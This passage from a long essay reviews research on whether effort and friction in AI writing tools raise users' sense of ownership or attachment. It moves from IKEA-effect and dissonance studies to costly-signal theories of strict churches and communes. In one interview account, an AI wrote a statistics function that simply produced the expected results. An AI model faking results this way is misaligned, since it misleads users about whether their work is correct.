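| Pride in competence | The finished thing is proof of the person's skill | The task was a real challenge and ended in success |
| Ownership | Work makes a thing feel like one's own, and people overvalue what is theirs | The person controlled the work and can keep the result |
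| Contrast | Almost anything seems better after discomfort | The discomfort has just ended, whatever its purpose |
| Inference | People judge how much they like a thing by how hard they worked for it | They chose the work and had no firm opinion beforehand |

Dissonance explains the initiation experiments better than it explains the Lego results. If people were only justifying their effort, those who built a set and took it apart should have valued it at least as much as those who just built it, because they had worked longer and had less to show for it. Instead, their bids dropped sharply. That fits pride in competence better, since they no longer had a finished model to be proud of. Mochon, Norton and Ariely developed this explanation in a companion paper in 2012. But pride doesn't easily explain why the future club members thought less of the group when they heard that they had passed.

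Norton's team also used the Lego result to argue that ownership doesn't explain the effect. People who took their sets apart had handled the pieces for longer than anyone else, so they should have bid the most if possession or touch were the cause. That argument leaves out psychological ownership, a feeling that may depend on having made something that still exists. Sarstedt and colleagues (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, found the effect again and concluded that this feeling explained it. Researchers who studied children aged three to six concluded instead that ownership was probably not the main cause and that children's creations were closely tied to how they saw themselves. The age difference may explain the disagreement, which remains unresolved.

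Contrast did not explain the results of the shock experiment, but it may play a part elsewhere. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola cite evidence that rats, pigeons, starlings and even locusts place more value on food that follows greater effort. Locusts are probably not justifying past decisions. A tired or hungry animal may find the food more rewarding, and people may sometimes react the same way.

Inference is the hardest explanation to separate from dissonance because both depend on choice. Someone who worked under orders learns nothing about their own tastes from having done so. Inference differs mainly in that it needs no discomfort, but researchers have no direct measure of dissonance to check whether any was present.

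Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025), in *Effort paradox redux*, also consider whether the added value is partly an illusion. People may feel good about an outcome and mistakenly credit the effort that led to it. This would fit the Lego result, since people left with loose bricks have little to feel good about.

The explanations can also be true together. People who endure something to join a group may be justifying what they went through, while people who make something may be proud of it or feel that it is theirs. So a finding about one kind of effort may not apply to the other.

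### How well the findings have held up

The evidence for the IKEA effect is fairly good. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) pooled 55 studies with 5,454 participants. In the 45 that measured valuation, people who had put effort into a product valued it 0.57 standard deviations more than people who had not, a moderate effect. But studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.38, with a plausible range of 0.25 to 0.51. Results also varied widely between studies.

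Some of that variation matters for software. The effect was largest, at 0.75, for physical products that people assembled without customising. It was 0.63 for digital products that people customised, but only 0.29 for digital products they assembled without customising, where the data were consistent with no effect. Pelled had expected customisation to strengthen the effect for physical products too, but it appeared to weaken it, so the pattern needs a direct test. If the pattern is real, someone who follows fixed steps on a screen may not come to value the result much more.

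Pelled's analysis also gives some support to ownership as an explanation. Studies in which effort increased feelings of ownership more tended to find a larger effect on value. Effects on people's view of themselves did not predict how much value rose, but only four studies had measured them, too few to rule out pride as an explanation. How much people liked a product didn't predict the effect on its value either, so a high price doesn't always mean that people are fond of the product.

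A newer experiment suggests that effort can make people value an organisation more, as well as a product. *Value through cognitive effort* reports a study of 801 people, with the analysis planned in advance. After doing a mentally demanding task for the benefit of an environmental organisation, people were more likely to donate bonus money to it than to an alternative organisation. The participants had not built anything they could keep, but they were working for a cause, which may inspire more goodwill than a company does.

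Initiation has been studied less, partly because few ethics committees would now allow strong electric shocks. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the 1959 design with 70 people and gave about half of them an outside reward for completing the initiation. If dissonance is at work, a reward should weaken the effect by giving people another reason for their effort. Kamau found that severity and reward interacted. The British Psychological Society's article nonetheless counts the study as a failed replication, and suggests that its initiation, a set of subtraction problems, was too unlike a real one. If mental arithmetic is too mild or too ordinary to produce the effect, much of the friction designers add to software may also be.

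The largest recent test of dissonance theory used a different method, induced compliance, in which people argue for a position they oppose. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. One group wrote an essay against their own view after being reminded that they could decline, a second was told to write one by the experimenter, and a third chose to write about something neutral. According to the theory, people who felt free to decline should have moved furthest towards the view in their essay, because they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they had written.

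Attitudes did not differ significantly between people who had felt free and people who had followed instructions. Both groups differed from the people who wrote the neutral essay, so arguing for a view seemed to bring people closer to it. They may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments, which would not require dissonance.

The result casts doubt on the role of choice, which the theory uses to explain why people can't excuse what they did. It also weakens confidence in the theory as a whole, because induced compliance had produced larger effects than other ways of studying dissonance. The study that Vaidis and colleagues used as their model had only ten people in each group and reported an implausibly large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. In *When replication fails*, a later reply to commentators, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) found small samples and a lack of open data practices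 throughout this literature.

But nobody in the 39 laboratories had to suffer or work to obtain anything, so the experiment did not test effort justification. It also did not test the IKEA effect, which pride or ownership could produce even if dissonance theory were wrong.

### When friction could have this effect

On this evidence, premise 2 is true under some conditions. Effort can make people value something more, but the increase is moderate at best and depends on the kind of effort and its outcome. For a friction design to have this effect, users would probably have to choose the effort, complete the task and credit themselves with the result.

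Dissonance theory suggests that students will become more attached to an assistant that requires a draft if they turn on the requirement themselves than if their university imposes it, because those who turn it on can't say they had no choice. After the 2024 replication, though, choice is the least certain of these conditions. Volunteers may also have liked demanding tools from the start, so researchers would need to assign the requirement at random, as Aronson and Mills did, or compare volunteers with one another.

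The evidence that completion matters is stronger. A student who gives up because the assistant asks for too much, or who hits a usage limit halfway through an essay, is in the same position as the people who had to leave their box unfinished. Credit matters because pride and ownership both depend on it. A student who writes a rough draft and then sees the assistant replace every sentence has a finished essay, but may not feel that they wrote it.

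The effort also has to be large enough to need justifying or to feel like an achievement. Reading out five harmless words made no detectable difference to how much the women liked the group, and one extra click is probably no more burdensome. But too much effort can make people value the outcome less. Marcowski, Bialaszek and Winkielman (2025) found that extra effort raised the value of an outcome for some people and lowered it for others. For some, a little effort raised the value and more effort reduced it. Designers therefore can't assume that the same requirement will affect all users alike.

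Empty friction is the least likely kind to have this effect. Someone who holds down a set of keys to see an answer has made nothing to be proud of. Dissonance could still raise their opinion of the tool, but only if they had freely accepted the requirement and found it quite unpleasant, and most people who disliked it that much would turn it off.

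## Owning the work versus being attached to the tool

Premise 3 holds only if effort makes people value the tool more, as well as the product. It may not, since a carpenter can be proud of a table without caring who made the saw. The self-assembly experiments did not test whether effort affects how people value the tool.

In several recent studies, researchers asked people how much AI-assisted work felt like their own. None of the studies in this section measured attachment to the assistant, so they provide only indirect evidence about premise 3.

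### Six kinds of friction

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) makes the widest comparison. In the study, 24 people each wrote eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. They wrote one with ordinary ChatGPT, one alone, and one with each of six friction designs, in varying order. After each paragraph, they rated their workload and, on a five-point scale, whether they felt "a strong sense of personal ownership over this writing". Later, after an interview and 50 arithmetic problems, they tried to recall what they had written and to pick out one of their own sentences from four.

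With ordinary ChatGPT, ownership averaged 2.00 out of 5, and recall averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the changes from those averages and the change in workload.

| Condition | What it involved | Ownership | Workload | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | No AI | +2.71 | +3.44 | +0.50 |
| Elenchus | The assistant only asks questions | +2.25 | +5.59 | +0.40 |
| Think Multiplier | The user writes at least 20 words and gets about half as many back | +1.92 | +5.73 | +0.23 |
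| Less is More | Each reply is one sentence long | +1.38 | +4.56 | +0.21 |
| Timer Lockout | The user moves a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | +1.21 | +5.65 | +0.29 |
| User Echo | The user drafts an answer before the assistant replies | +1.04 | +2.13 | +0.07 |
| Hold Reveal | The user holds down four keys to see the reply | +1.00 | +4.55 | +0.23 |

Every design raised ownership significantly, and every design except User Echo significantly improved recall. Only Less is More and Elenchus significantly improved recognition. Nearly everyone using those two designs picked out their own sentence, compared with 63 percent of people using ChatGPT.

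People who used Hold Reveal felt that their paragraph about nuclear power was more their own, but this may be because they had to do more of the writing, rather than because of effort justification. Holding down 1, 2, 9 and 0 added nothing to the paragraph, but it kept both hands busy, which made it impractical to copy the assistant's reply. Timer Lockout blocked copying altogether. Participants said both designs made the assistant's text hard to reuse, so they had to reconstruct it or write their own. One said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself."

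Hold Reveal changed who wrote the paragraph, so it did more than add friction. A cleaner test would let people copy the reply after holding down the keys. If their sense of ownership still rose, the effort itself would be the more likely cause.

The workload ratings are also evidence against effort as the main cause of ownership. People felt most ownership of what they wrote alone, even though they finished faster that way than with any of the six designs and found it less demanding than five of them. Timer Lockout and Elenchus were about equally demanding, yet Elenchus raised ownership by nearly twice as much. Users had to produce more of the text themselves with Elenchus, which never supplied any prose, than with Timer Lockout, which supplied a full answer that was awkward to read.

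When Chen and Gero asked participants to define ownership, 17 of the 24 said it grew with the human share of the work and shrank with reliance on the AI. The ranking of the designs is less certain than the overall rise in ownership, because the sample was small and the reported tests compare each design with ChatGPT, not with the other designs.

If people's sense of ownership depends on how much of the work they did, a high rating may mean that the assistant contributed little. Ownership was highest when participants had no assistant to become attached to. Someone might still feel grateful to an assistant whose questions helped them write a good paragraph, as people often do to a demanding teacher. Chen and Gero asked only one question about ownership, and it was about the text, so the answers can't show whether participants felt such gratitude.

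The interviews give a few hints about how people saw the designs themselves. One participant found Elenchus "pretty helpful" because its questions suggested directions to think in. Another, who already knew what they wanted to argue, found the same questions frustrating. A third thought that Timer Lockout could only frustrate people. When the researchers asked participants to design their own assistant, many described one that could switch between asking questions and helping directly, or that let them turn friction on and off. These are preferences for features, which a rival product could satisfy just as well.

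User Echo, the design most like the essay assistant that makes a student write a draft first, had results among the weakest. Chen and Gero suggest that the draft involved users only at the start, because the assistant could then give them nearly complete prose to adopt. One participant wrote down what they knew about space exploration, then asked for a summary of 50 to 75 words, almost exactly the length of the assignment.

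Yet in the interviews, User Echo was the second most common choice for the friction design that gave people the greatest sense of ownership. They liked being asked for their own view before the assistant answered. Perhaps people thought mainly about the wording when they rated each paragraph, and about where the ideas came from when they looked back. Either way, a designer who wants students to feel that an essay is theirs probably also has to limit what the assistant writes after the draft.

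Some designs also increased use. People sent an average of 6.04 messages with Less is More and 2.13 with ChatGPT. One person asked separately for a thesis statement, a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. As with the guided mathematics tutor, the extra messages may only reflect how little each reply contained. Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal, which made each reply harder to read, did not lead people to send more messages than with ChatGPT.

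A few people avoided the intended effort, so premise 1 failed for them. With Think Multiplier, one participant padded requests with repeated letters, and another pasted in text the assistant had written earlier. Both met the required length without doing much more thinking.

### Longer prompts and a slider

Earlier research had linked ownership to how much people write. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, asked 31 people to produce stories of 150 to 200 words, either alone or by writing a prompt for a language model. They measured ownership on a seven-point scale, averaging four questions about ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection. Ownership averaged 1.80 when the prompt was three words long, 3.90 when it was 50 to 100 words, and 4.57 when it was 150 to 200 words. For stories people wrote alone,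 it averaged 6.29.

A second experiment, with 34 people, showed that the benefit of longer prompts levels off. Prompts of 200 to 250 words, longer than the story itself, gave people no greater sense of ownership than prompts of 150 to 200 words. Someone could therefore write a prompt that long and still feel that the story was less theirs than one they had written themselves.

A minimum prompt length would be too rigid for most real software, so Joshi and Vogel also tried a submit button that people had to hold down for longer if their prompt was short. The button roughly doubled the average prompt length, but that experiment did not focus on ownership.

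A follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026), compared an ordinary submit button with two alternatives that took more effort after a short prompt. One required people to hold the button down for up to a minute, and the other required them to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Writing more reduced the effort in both cases, and at 150 words the extra step disappeared.

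Among 29 participants, median ownership of the story was 28.25 out of 100 with the ordinary button, 41 with the held button and 47.5 with the slider. Median prompt length also rose, from 15 words to 35 and 49. But ownership was only weakly correlated with prompt length (0.28). It was more closely correlated with how mentally demanding people found the task (0.50) and how much effort they reported (0.42).

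This is better evidence for effort justification than Hold Reveal provides, because neither chore stopped people from using the AI's text. One participant said that moving the slider created "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". This comes close to describing effort justification, but it is one person's remark, and the questionnaire was about connection to the story, not the tool.

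There are other explanations. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so people may have become more involved as they got used to writing stories. People who cared about a story may also have thought harder about it and felt it was more theirs, without either causing the other. Mental demand is also different from physical effort. Some participants said the delay gave them time to reflect or prompted them to add detail, so part of the effort went into the story. Comparing people who only moved the slider with people who expanded their prompt would help separate mental demand from physical effort.

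In a second experiment, with 30 new people, the software also suggested ways to expand the prompt. Median prompts grew to about 150 words with both chores, over 100 words longer than in the first experiment, but ownership was not significantly higher. Evidently, typing more isn't enough to increase ownership. Joshi and Vogel suggest that ideas from an AI may have made the story feel less like the user's own.

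In their 2024 paper, Joshi and Vogel point out that people who lose too much ownership when writing with others may avoid doing so again. They speculate that users may likewise come to dislike AI systems that take over their work, and may stop using them for work that is supposed to be their own. If so, friction that restores ownership could keep people using an assistant they would otherwise have dropped.

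Nobody in these experiments had the chance to stop using the assistant, so the idea remains untested. Even if it is right, people would keep using the assistant because it lets them do work they recognise as theirs, so any other tool that did the same should suit them equally well.

### When the AI does the work

Two other studies of ownership involved no friction, but they help explain what the ratings mean. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), Bergh, Vassar and their colleagues assigned computer science students to solve three short programming problems with either ChatGPT or Google search without AI features. They analysed results from 55 students.

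The ChatGPT group's code earned 89 percent of the marks, compared with 69 percent for the search group, which used Google. But immediately after the session, 48 percent of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line they had submitted, compared with 85 percent of the search group. When the researchers asked about the work 48 hours later, the ChatGPT group scored 39 percent and the search group 52 percent. The ChatGPT group considered 45 percent of the code their own, compared with 81 percent for the search group.

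The search group also spent longer on the problems, about 24 minutes against 16, so they may have remembered more because they had more time with the code. Among the students who used ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Comparing these two subgroups would not be a fair test of either approach, since the students chose their own.

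For premise 3, it matters that ownership of the work and enthusiasm for the tool can move in opposite directions. A student who gets 89 percent for code they barely recognise may be very keen to use ChatGPT next time. Another may be proud of a program that took 24 minutes of searching and feel nothing for Google. Bergh and Vassar didn't ask students which tool they would choose again, but because both cases are possible, a designer can't infer loyalty to a tool from pride in the work, or indifference from a lack of pride.

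Friction can also fail when the tool handles it badly. One student asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation was circular and contradictory, and the student ran out of time on the second problem. The student used an older model, and a current one might well do better.

The other paper asked about feelings closer to attachment, though still towards the work. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 people across three studies to recall a creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In the second study, 250 British adults rated their agreement with statements such as "It contains love". Work made alone averaged 5.60 out of 7, and work made with AI averaged 3.92. Participants also felt less authentic when making the AI-assisted work and less connected to the result.

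People said the AI-assisted work had taken less effort, so effort justification might explain why they loved it less. Carson and colleagues checked this by adjusting for perceived effort. The differences in love, authenticity and connection remained, while the differences in quality and enjoyment-driven motivation disappeared. Effort doesn't seem to fully explain why people loved the work less, although it may explain why they thought it was worse.

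The researchers' claim to have ruled out effort justification is too strong. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and it relied on people's memory of how hard they had worked. If those ratings were imprecise, adjusting for them would remove only part of effort's influence. People also chose which works to describe. For the work they made alone, 59 described a craft, hobby or do-it-yourself project, compared with 25 for the work they made with AI. People may love a hand-knitted jumper more than a logo for reasons unrelated to AI.

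Carson and colleagues measured connection by adapting a consumer research questionnaire that asks people how far a brand reflects who they are. They replaced the brand with the creative work. Someone studying friction could use both versions, asking about the essay and then about the assistant. If friction raised the score for the assistant, that would be direct evidence for premise 3, and for the kind of attachment that rests on how a product reflects who its user is.

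### Could working around an AI's faults create attachment?

The best direct case for attachment to the tool involves effort that no designer intended. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university about why they kept using language models they distrusted. All but one used such tools.

The students described a repeating cycle. The AI fails, for instance by inventing a citation, and the student finds a way to manage the problem. The student then finds a reason to tolerate the remaining risk, until the AI fails again. Managing the problems takes work, and 32 students rephrased their requests repeatedly, 31 checked answers against other sources, and 35 set rules about what they would not use AI for. One student asked for a recipe using only the ingredients at home, and three times in a row got one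 that needed others. The student learned to write more exact requests and eventually "got the hang of it".

Viana and colleagues propose that this labour may deepen people's engagement with the AI. They cite the IKEA effect and suggest that students may come to feel they own the way of working they have built, which could help them persist even when the tool frustrates them. They add that flattering replies may build trust, and that people who treat the model as a person may forgive its errors more easily.

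The proposal is plausible, but it differs from the writing experiments because a finished paragraph can be used without the assistant, while a method for getting good answers out of ChatGPT is of little use without ChatGPT or something like it. If people value what they build, they may be more likely to value a tool when they have built a way of using it.

But this is an interpretation from the researchers' discussion, and they did not test it. They did not measure how much students valued their methods, or whether those who had worked hardest were most reluctant to switch. They also acknowledge that interviews are poorly suited to detecting effects that people aren't aware of.

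Some of the students' accounts suggest the opposite. Twenty-two had given up on AI for particular tasks because it was too much trouble. One stopped using it to find research papers because it kept inventing them, and sorting the real ones from the fakes took as long as searching by hand. Another, a doctoral student who had relied on ChatGPT for statistical programming, forgot how to do basic operations and then found that the AI had written a function that simply generated the expected results. That student went back to documentation and programming forums, and now turns to AI last.

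This fits the result with the unfinished IKEA boxes. A workaround that succeeds may give a student something to be proud of, whereas two hours of fruitless prompting leave only frustration. The same faults could make some people more committed and drive others away. A survey of the people who stayed would miss those who left.

Viana and colleagues attribute continued use mainly to outside pressure. Students felt that their workload, their peers and the job market left them little choice, and non-native English speakers also wanted to compete on equal terms with native speakers. If dissonance theory is right about choice, this pressure weakens the case for effort justification, because students can already explain their effort by saying that everyone else uses the tool. Pride in a clever workaround could still have an effect.

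Usefulness probably explains a good deal as well, since a tool can be unreliable and annoying but still quicker than the alternative. Twenty-nine students justified their use by its efficiency, while 17 mentioned institutional demands and 15 mentioned their peers.

One student did defend the tool, which resembles attachment. This student, whose first language is Burmese, documented the use of ChatGPT in a qualifying paper and argued for it when some professors objected. But the student compared ChatGPT with a calculator or a statistics package, and defended it as a way to give people who think in other languages access to academic publishing. Any assistant that wrote good English would have served this purpose, and the student criticised ChatGPT for its poor Burmese. Twelve other students compared answers from different models, a sensible precaution that does not suggest devotion to any one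 of them.

### Attachment and the cost of switching

People who have put work into a tool may also stay because of switching costs, meaning whatever they would lose or have to redo by moving to another product. With an AI assistant, these could include prompts tuned to one model, a saved memory of the user's projects and preferences, and custom set-ups such as instructions or connections to other software. People can stay to keep these things without being fond of the assistant.

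Suppose a solicitor has saved 40 prompts in one assistant and would need six hours to rebuild them in another. If the new assistant saved her 15 minutes a week, she would need 24 weeks to recover that time. Refusing to switch for a two-month project would make sense even if she disliked her current assistant. If she expected to do the same work for five years, the rebuilding time would no longer explain a refusal to switch. Attachment might explain it, but so might habit or doubt that the new assistant was better.

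Switching costs depend on the work someone would have to do to change tools, whereas effort justification depends on the work they have already done. The two usually go together, because the person who spent longest on a set-up also has most to rebuild. But someone who spent 20 hours on a set-up and can export it with one click has put in a lot of effort and faces almost no switching cost. A colleague who was given the same set-up ready-made and can't export it has put in no effort but would lose a lot by leaving.

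Some features could both help users think and make it harder for them to switch to another tool. Viana and colleagues suggest that an assistant could keep a user-controlled record of which tasks the user has delegated, taken back, or decided to do alone. Such a record might be valuable to a student trying to protect their writing skills. After two years, it would also be a reason not to switch, unless the student could take the record with them.

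An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by borrowing from the storage-box study. Researchers would randomly assign people either to build a set-up for an assistant or to receive an identical one ready-made. After a few weeks, they would offer everyone a better assistant. Half of each group could transfer their set-up without any extra effort, and the other half would have to leave it behind. The researchers would also need to check that the set-up worked as well on the new assistant, because prompts that suit one model may not suit another.

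If people refused to switch assistants mainly when they had to leave their set-up behind, whether or not they had built it, switching costs would be the likely reason. If people who had built their set-up were the most reluctant to leave it behind but switched readily when they could take it with them, they would be attached to what they had made. There would be good evidence that their effort had attached them to the assistant itself only if they still refused more often than people who hadn't built theirs, even when they could take the set-up with them.

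## Costly signals and strict churches

Members of a strict church give things up in front of one another, and each member's sacrifices affect the rest. Economists and anthropologists have used this to explain why demanding religious groups often have devoted members. Unlike effort justification, a rival explanation, theirs works even if members' sacrifices don't distort their opinion of the church. A student who builds a set-up for an AI assistant, by contrast, works alone, and nobody else gains or loses much by it.

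### When a cost reveals commitment

A costly signal is an act that reveals a hidden quality because people who lack the quality would find the act too burdensome. It must therefore be less burdensome for people who have the quality. McBride (2014), in *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, states the same condition for churches, whose demands keep out uncommitted people only if committed people find those demands easier to meet.

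Suppose membership of a congregation is worth 10 points to anyone, and members must keep every Saturday free of work and entertainment. A devout woman who would have spent most Saturdays in prayer would lose 4 points by following the rule. A man who mainly wants the communal lunches would lose 12. She joins and he doesn't, so other members can tell from her presence that she is devout. If each would lose 8 points, both would join, and other members couldn't tell from their presence whether either was devout. If each would lose 12, neither would join.

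A sacrifice that is the same for everyone can still sort people if some of them get more out of the group. *Religious Clubs* (Carvalho, 2018) describes a model in which people prefer the company of others with similar backgrounds or tastes. A minority group can keep outsiders away by asking the same sacrifice of everyone, because outsiders would enjoy its company less and so have less reason to make that sacrifice.

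A signal must also have an audience and be hard to fake. In *Why aren't we all Hutterites?* (2003), the anthropologist Richard Sosis develops William Irons's theory that rituals are "hard-to-fake" signs of commitment to a religious group. Members who have seen one another perform these rituals may find it easier to cooperate.

A compulsory draft in a writing assistant does badly on all these counts. It takes fluent writers the least effort, so completing it shows writing skill rather than loyalty to the assistant. A fluent student who doesn't care about the tool can finish it easily, while a devoted student with dyslexia may find it hard. Usually nobody else sees the draft, and another AI can fake it in seconds.

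### Free riders in the pews

In the summer of 1967, college students from around the United States gathered in San Francisco's Haight-Ashbury district, played music in the park, and gave away food, clothing and medical care. The movement made the national news. When the students returned the next year, other people came for the free food and rent but had no interest in the movement's ideals, and the movement collapsed. Carvalho tells the story to introduce the problem of free riders, who enjoy what a group produces without contributing to it.

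Churches have the same problem because much of what they offer is a club good, a benefit that a group's members produce together and only they enjoy. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) modelled religion as a club good that each member gets more out of when the others take part more. A hymn sounds better when the whole congregation sings, and someone who mumbles makes the service slightly worse for everyone.

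Churches can't easily charge fees or expel people who contribute too little, because sincerity is hard to observe, many religious groups have taboos about money, and a group that wants converts can't easily turn people away. Iannaccone argued that odd or stigmatising demands deter these people indirectly. Other members can see whether a man wears side curls or refuses a glass of wine, even if they don't know how hard he prays.

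Such demands help in two ways. The first is screening, where demands drive away less committed people and so change who stays. The second is substitution, where demands make one activity less attractive relative to another and so change what people do. For example, a Latter-day Saint who may not drink alcohol gets less out of an evening in a bar, so an evening at church becomes more attractive by comparison. In a 1994 article, Iannaccone defined strictness by this second effect, writing that a strict group "limits and thereby increases the cost of nongroup activities" (quoted in Ferguson, 2014, *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth*).

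In Iannaccone's model, a strict church has better services because its members take part, and they stay because they would get less elsewhere. They don't overvalue the church. Premise 4 requires users to be more loyal than a tool's quality warrants, and the model gives no reason to expect that. If friction affected AI users as strictness affects these congregations, it would make the tool better, and users' loyalty would be sensible.

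Survey data broadly fit the model. McBride tabulates answers from the General Social Survey, a large American survey, for 1987 to 1989. Members of strict denominations gave their churches an average of $839 a year, or 3.4 percent of their income. Members of less strict ones gave $473, or 2.2 percent. There were exceptions, since Latter-day Saints gave 6.2 percent but Jehovah's Witnesses gave only 2.0 percent, less than Presbyterians. (Witnesses contribute a great deal of time by preaching from door to door.)

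In the 1988 survey, members also rated, from 0 to 4, how well their church met their spiritual needs. Strict churches averaged 3.19 and the others 2.82. McBride calls these figures only suggestive, because people choose their own church and some denominations had very few respondents. For example, the Latter-day Saints' average of 3.81 came from 22 people.

Strict churches also tolerate more free riding than the model implies. Nearly 8 million Jehovah's Witnesses preach each month, and McBride estimates that a similar number of people attend meetings without contributing actively. He argues that churches need such people because newcomers take time to learn a faith and start to care about it. A congregation that turned away everyone who wasn't yet committed would eventually run out of members. Similarly, an AI tool that imposed all its friction in the first session might lose people who would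 have grown to value it.

### Sacrifice without religion

In a real church, screening and substitution operate alongside shared beliefs and friendships, and some people may simply like making sacrifices. *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) tested screening and substitution in a non-religious laboratory game. A 2010 draft describes the experiment in detail.

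Students at George Mason University played anonymously in groups of four. Each received ten tokens and decided how many to give to the group. In the ordinary game, each token kept earned its owner 1.00 experimental dollars, and each token given earned every member, including the giver, 0.40. Giving a token therefore cost the giver a net 0.60 but produced 1.60 for the group.

In the sacrifice game, a group could reduce what its members earned from the tokens they kept. With a sacrifice of 0.40, a kept token earned 0.60 instead of 1.00, and nobody received the difference. A token given to the group still earned 0.40 for each member, so the net cost of giving it fell from 0.60 to 0.20.

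| | No sacrifice | Sacrifice of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the owner from a kept token | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Return to the giver from a given token | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Net cost of giving one token | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Each player's earnings if all four give everything | 16 | 16 |
| Each player's earnings if all four keep everything | 10 | 6 |
| Earnings of one who keeps everything while three give everything | 22 | 18 |

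Keeping everything is still the most profitable choice for a selfish player, but the sacrifice makes it less tempting. When the other three players give everything, a free rider gains 6 in the ordinary game and only 2 in the sacrifice game. The sacrifice also meets the condition for a costly signal. It reduces only the tokens a player keeps, so someone who keeps all ten loses 4, while someone who gives them all away loses nothing.

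Players chose their own level of sacrifice by naming a return on kept tokens between 0.55 and 0.95. The researchers ranked these choices, put the four people who wanted the smallest sacrifice in one group, the next four in another, and so on. Each group then played with the average of its members' chosen returns. A purely selfish player who expected nothing from the others would have chosen 0.95, the smallest sacrifice.

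Of 120 students, 51 chose a larger sacrifice than they had to. The researchers could also identify free riders beforehand, because half the students first played the ordinary game and stated how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. Twelve said they would give nothing, or almost nothing, whatever the others gave. None of those 12 later chose a larger sacrifice, compared with 14 of the 25 who said they would give more when others gave more.

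Members of groups with larger sacrifices also gave more. Among students who had already played the ordinary game, they gave an average of 3.75 tokens each, compared with 1.34 in groups with the smallest sacrifice. Among those who hadn't, the averages were 4.89 and 2.50.

Either effect could explain these differences, since generous people had chosen to sacrifice and the sacrifice had then reduced what they gave up by contributing. To separate the two, the researchers ran extra sessions in which they randomly assigned another 40 students to a level of sacrifice. The table shows the average number of tokens each person contributed, excluding the medium-sacrifice groups.

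| Round and sacrifice | Players chose their sacrifice | Researchers assigned it |
|---|---|---|
| First round, high | 7.00 | 4.06 |
| First round, smallest | 1.92 | 4.50 |
| Second round, high | 7.25 | 4.38 |
| Second round, smallest | 1.40 | 1.83 |

Screening made a large difference. People in high-sacrifice groups gave about three tokens more when they chose the sacrifice than when the researchers imposed it. Some of that gain may be indirect, because players who give more when others do may give more when they expect their group to be cooperative.

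The evidence for substitution is weaker. If cheaper giving alone made people give more, students assigned a high sacrifice should have given more than those assigned the smallest. They gave slightly less in the first round (4.06 tokens against 4.50) but much more in the second (4.38 against 1.83). Each of these conditions had only 12 to 16 people, so neither round is conclusive. Aimone and colleagues report both effects in their published abstract, while Carvalho describes the results as "substitution and especially screening".

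Average earnings were slightly higher in groups with larger sacrifices, though joining one was risky. A free rider who joined could profit from the others' generosity, but would lose money on every kept token if they weren't generous. According to the draft, free riders would have come out ahead only about half the time.

None of this required attachment. The players were strangers who never learned each other's names, and the researchers measured contributions and earnings, not affection. A group can have generous members and few free riders without anyone becoming fond of it. High contributions to a church, or heavy use of a demanding tool, are therefore weak evidence of attachment.

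### Do demands keep real groups alive?

Researchers can't randomly assign people to religions, so they have turned to historical records. Communes are useful to study because members have to share work, and the group fails if too many stop doing it. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected data on the constraints and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members.

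The religious communes were stricter than the secular ones and lasted far longer. Religious communes that demanded more of their members also tended to survive longer, but greater demands made no such difference among the secular communes. Members may accept a ban on coffee if they believe God requires it, but resent the same ban if a committee invented it. If that result is general, it is evidence against the idea that friction will bind software users together, because they are a secular group.

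More recent communes give less support to the theory. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) followed 454 American communes listed in a 1995 directory and found that 85 had disbanded by 2000. Among religious communes, 86 percent survived, compared with 78 percent of the others. This difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other characteristics. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive.

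The study also included two direct measures of cost. Of the communes that charged a fee to join, 88 percent survived, compared with 83 percent of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Communes whose members had to share their income survived about as often as the rest. Neither measure predicted survival in the full analysis.

Bader and colleagues' conclusion that earlier researchers had almost invariably got the effect of religion wrong is too strong. Missing data reduced the full analysis to 233 communes, and the estimates for religion and joining fees were both positive but too imprecise to rule out sizeable effects. A joining fee is also a poor measure of strictness. Members pay it once, and it doesn't make life outside the commune any less attractive afterwards, so it can screen people but can't cause substitution.

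Reverse causation is a problem for all such comparisons. A commune of committed people can adopt rules that a half-hearted one would vote down, so commitment may produce strictness instead of the other way round. A thriving group can also withstand the loss of a few members over a new prohibition. Hungerman, writing in *The Future of Children*, says it is hard to separate cause from correlation partly because religious groups are voluntary.

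The same difficulty affects the debate about why strict American churches grew while liberal ones declined. In 1972, Dean Kelley of the National Council of Churches argued that conservative churches were growing because they demanded more and offered more meaning in return. Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004) describes how the sociologists Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde tried to refute Kelley's thesis with a simpler explanation, that conservative women had more children.

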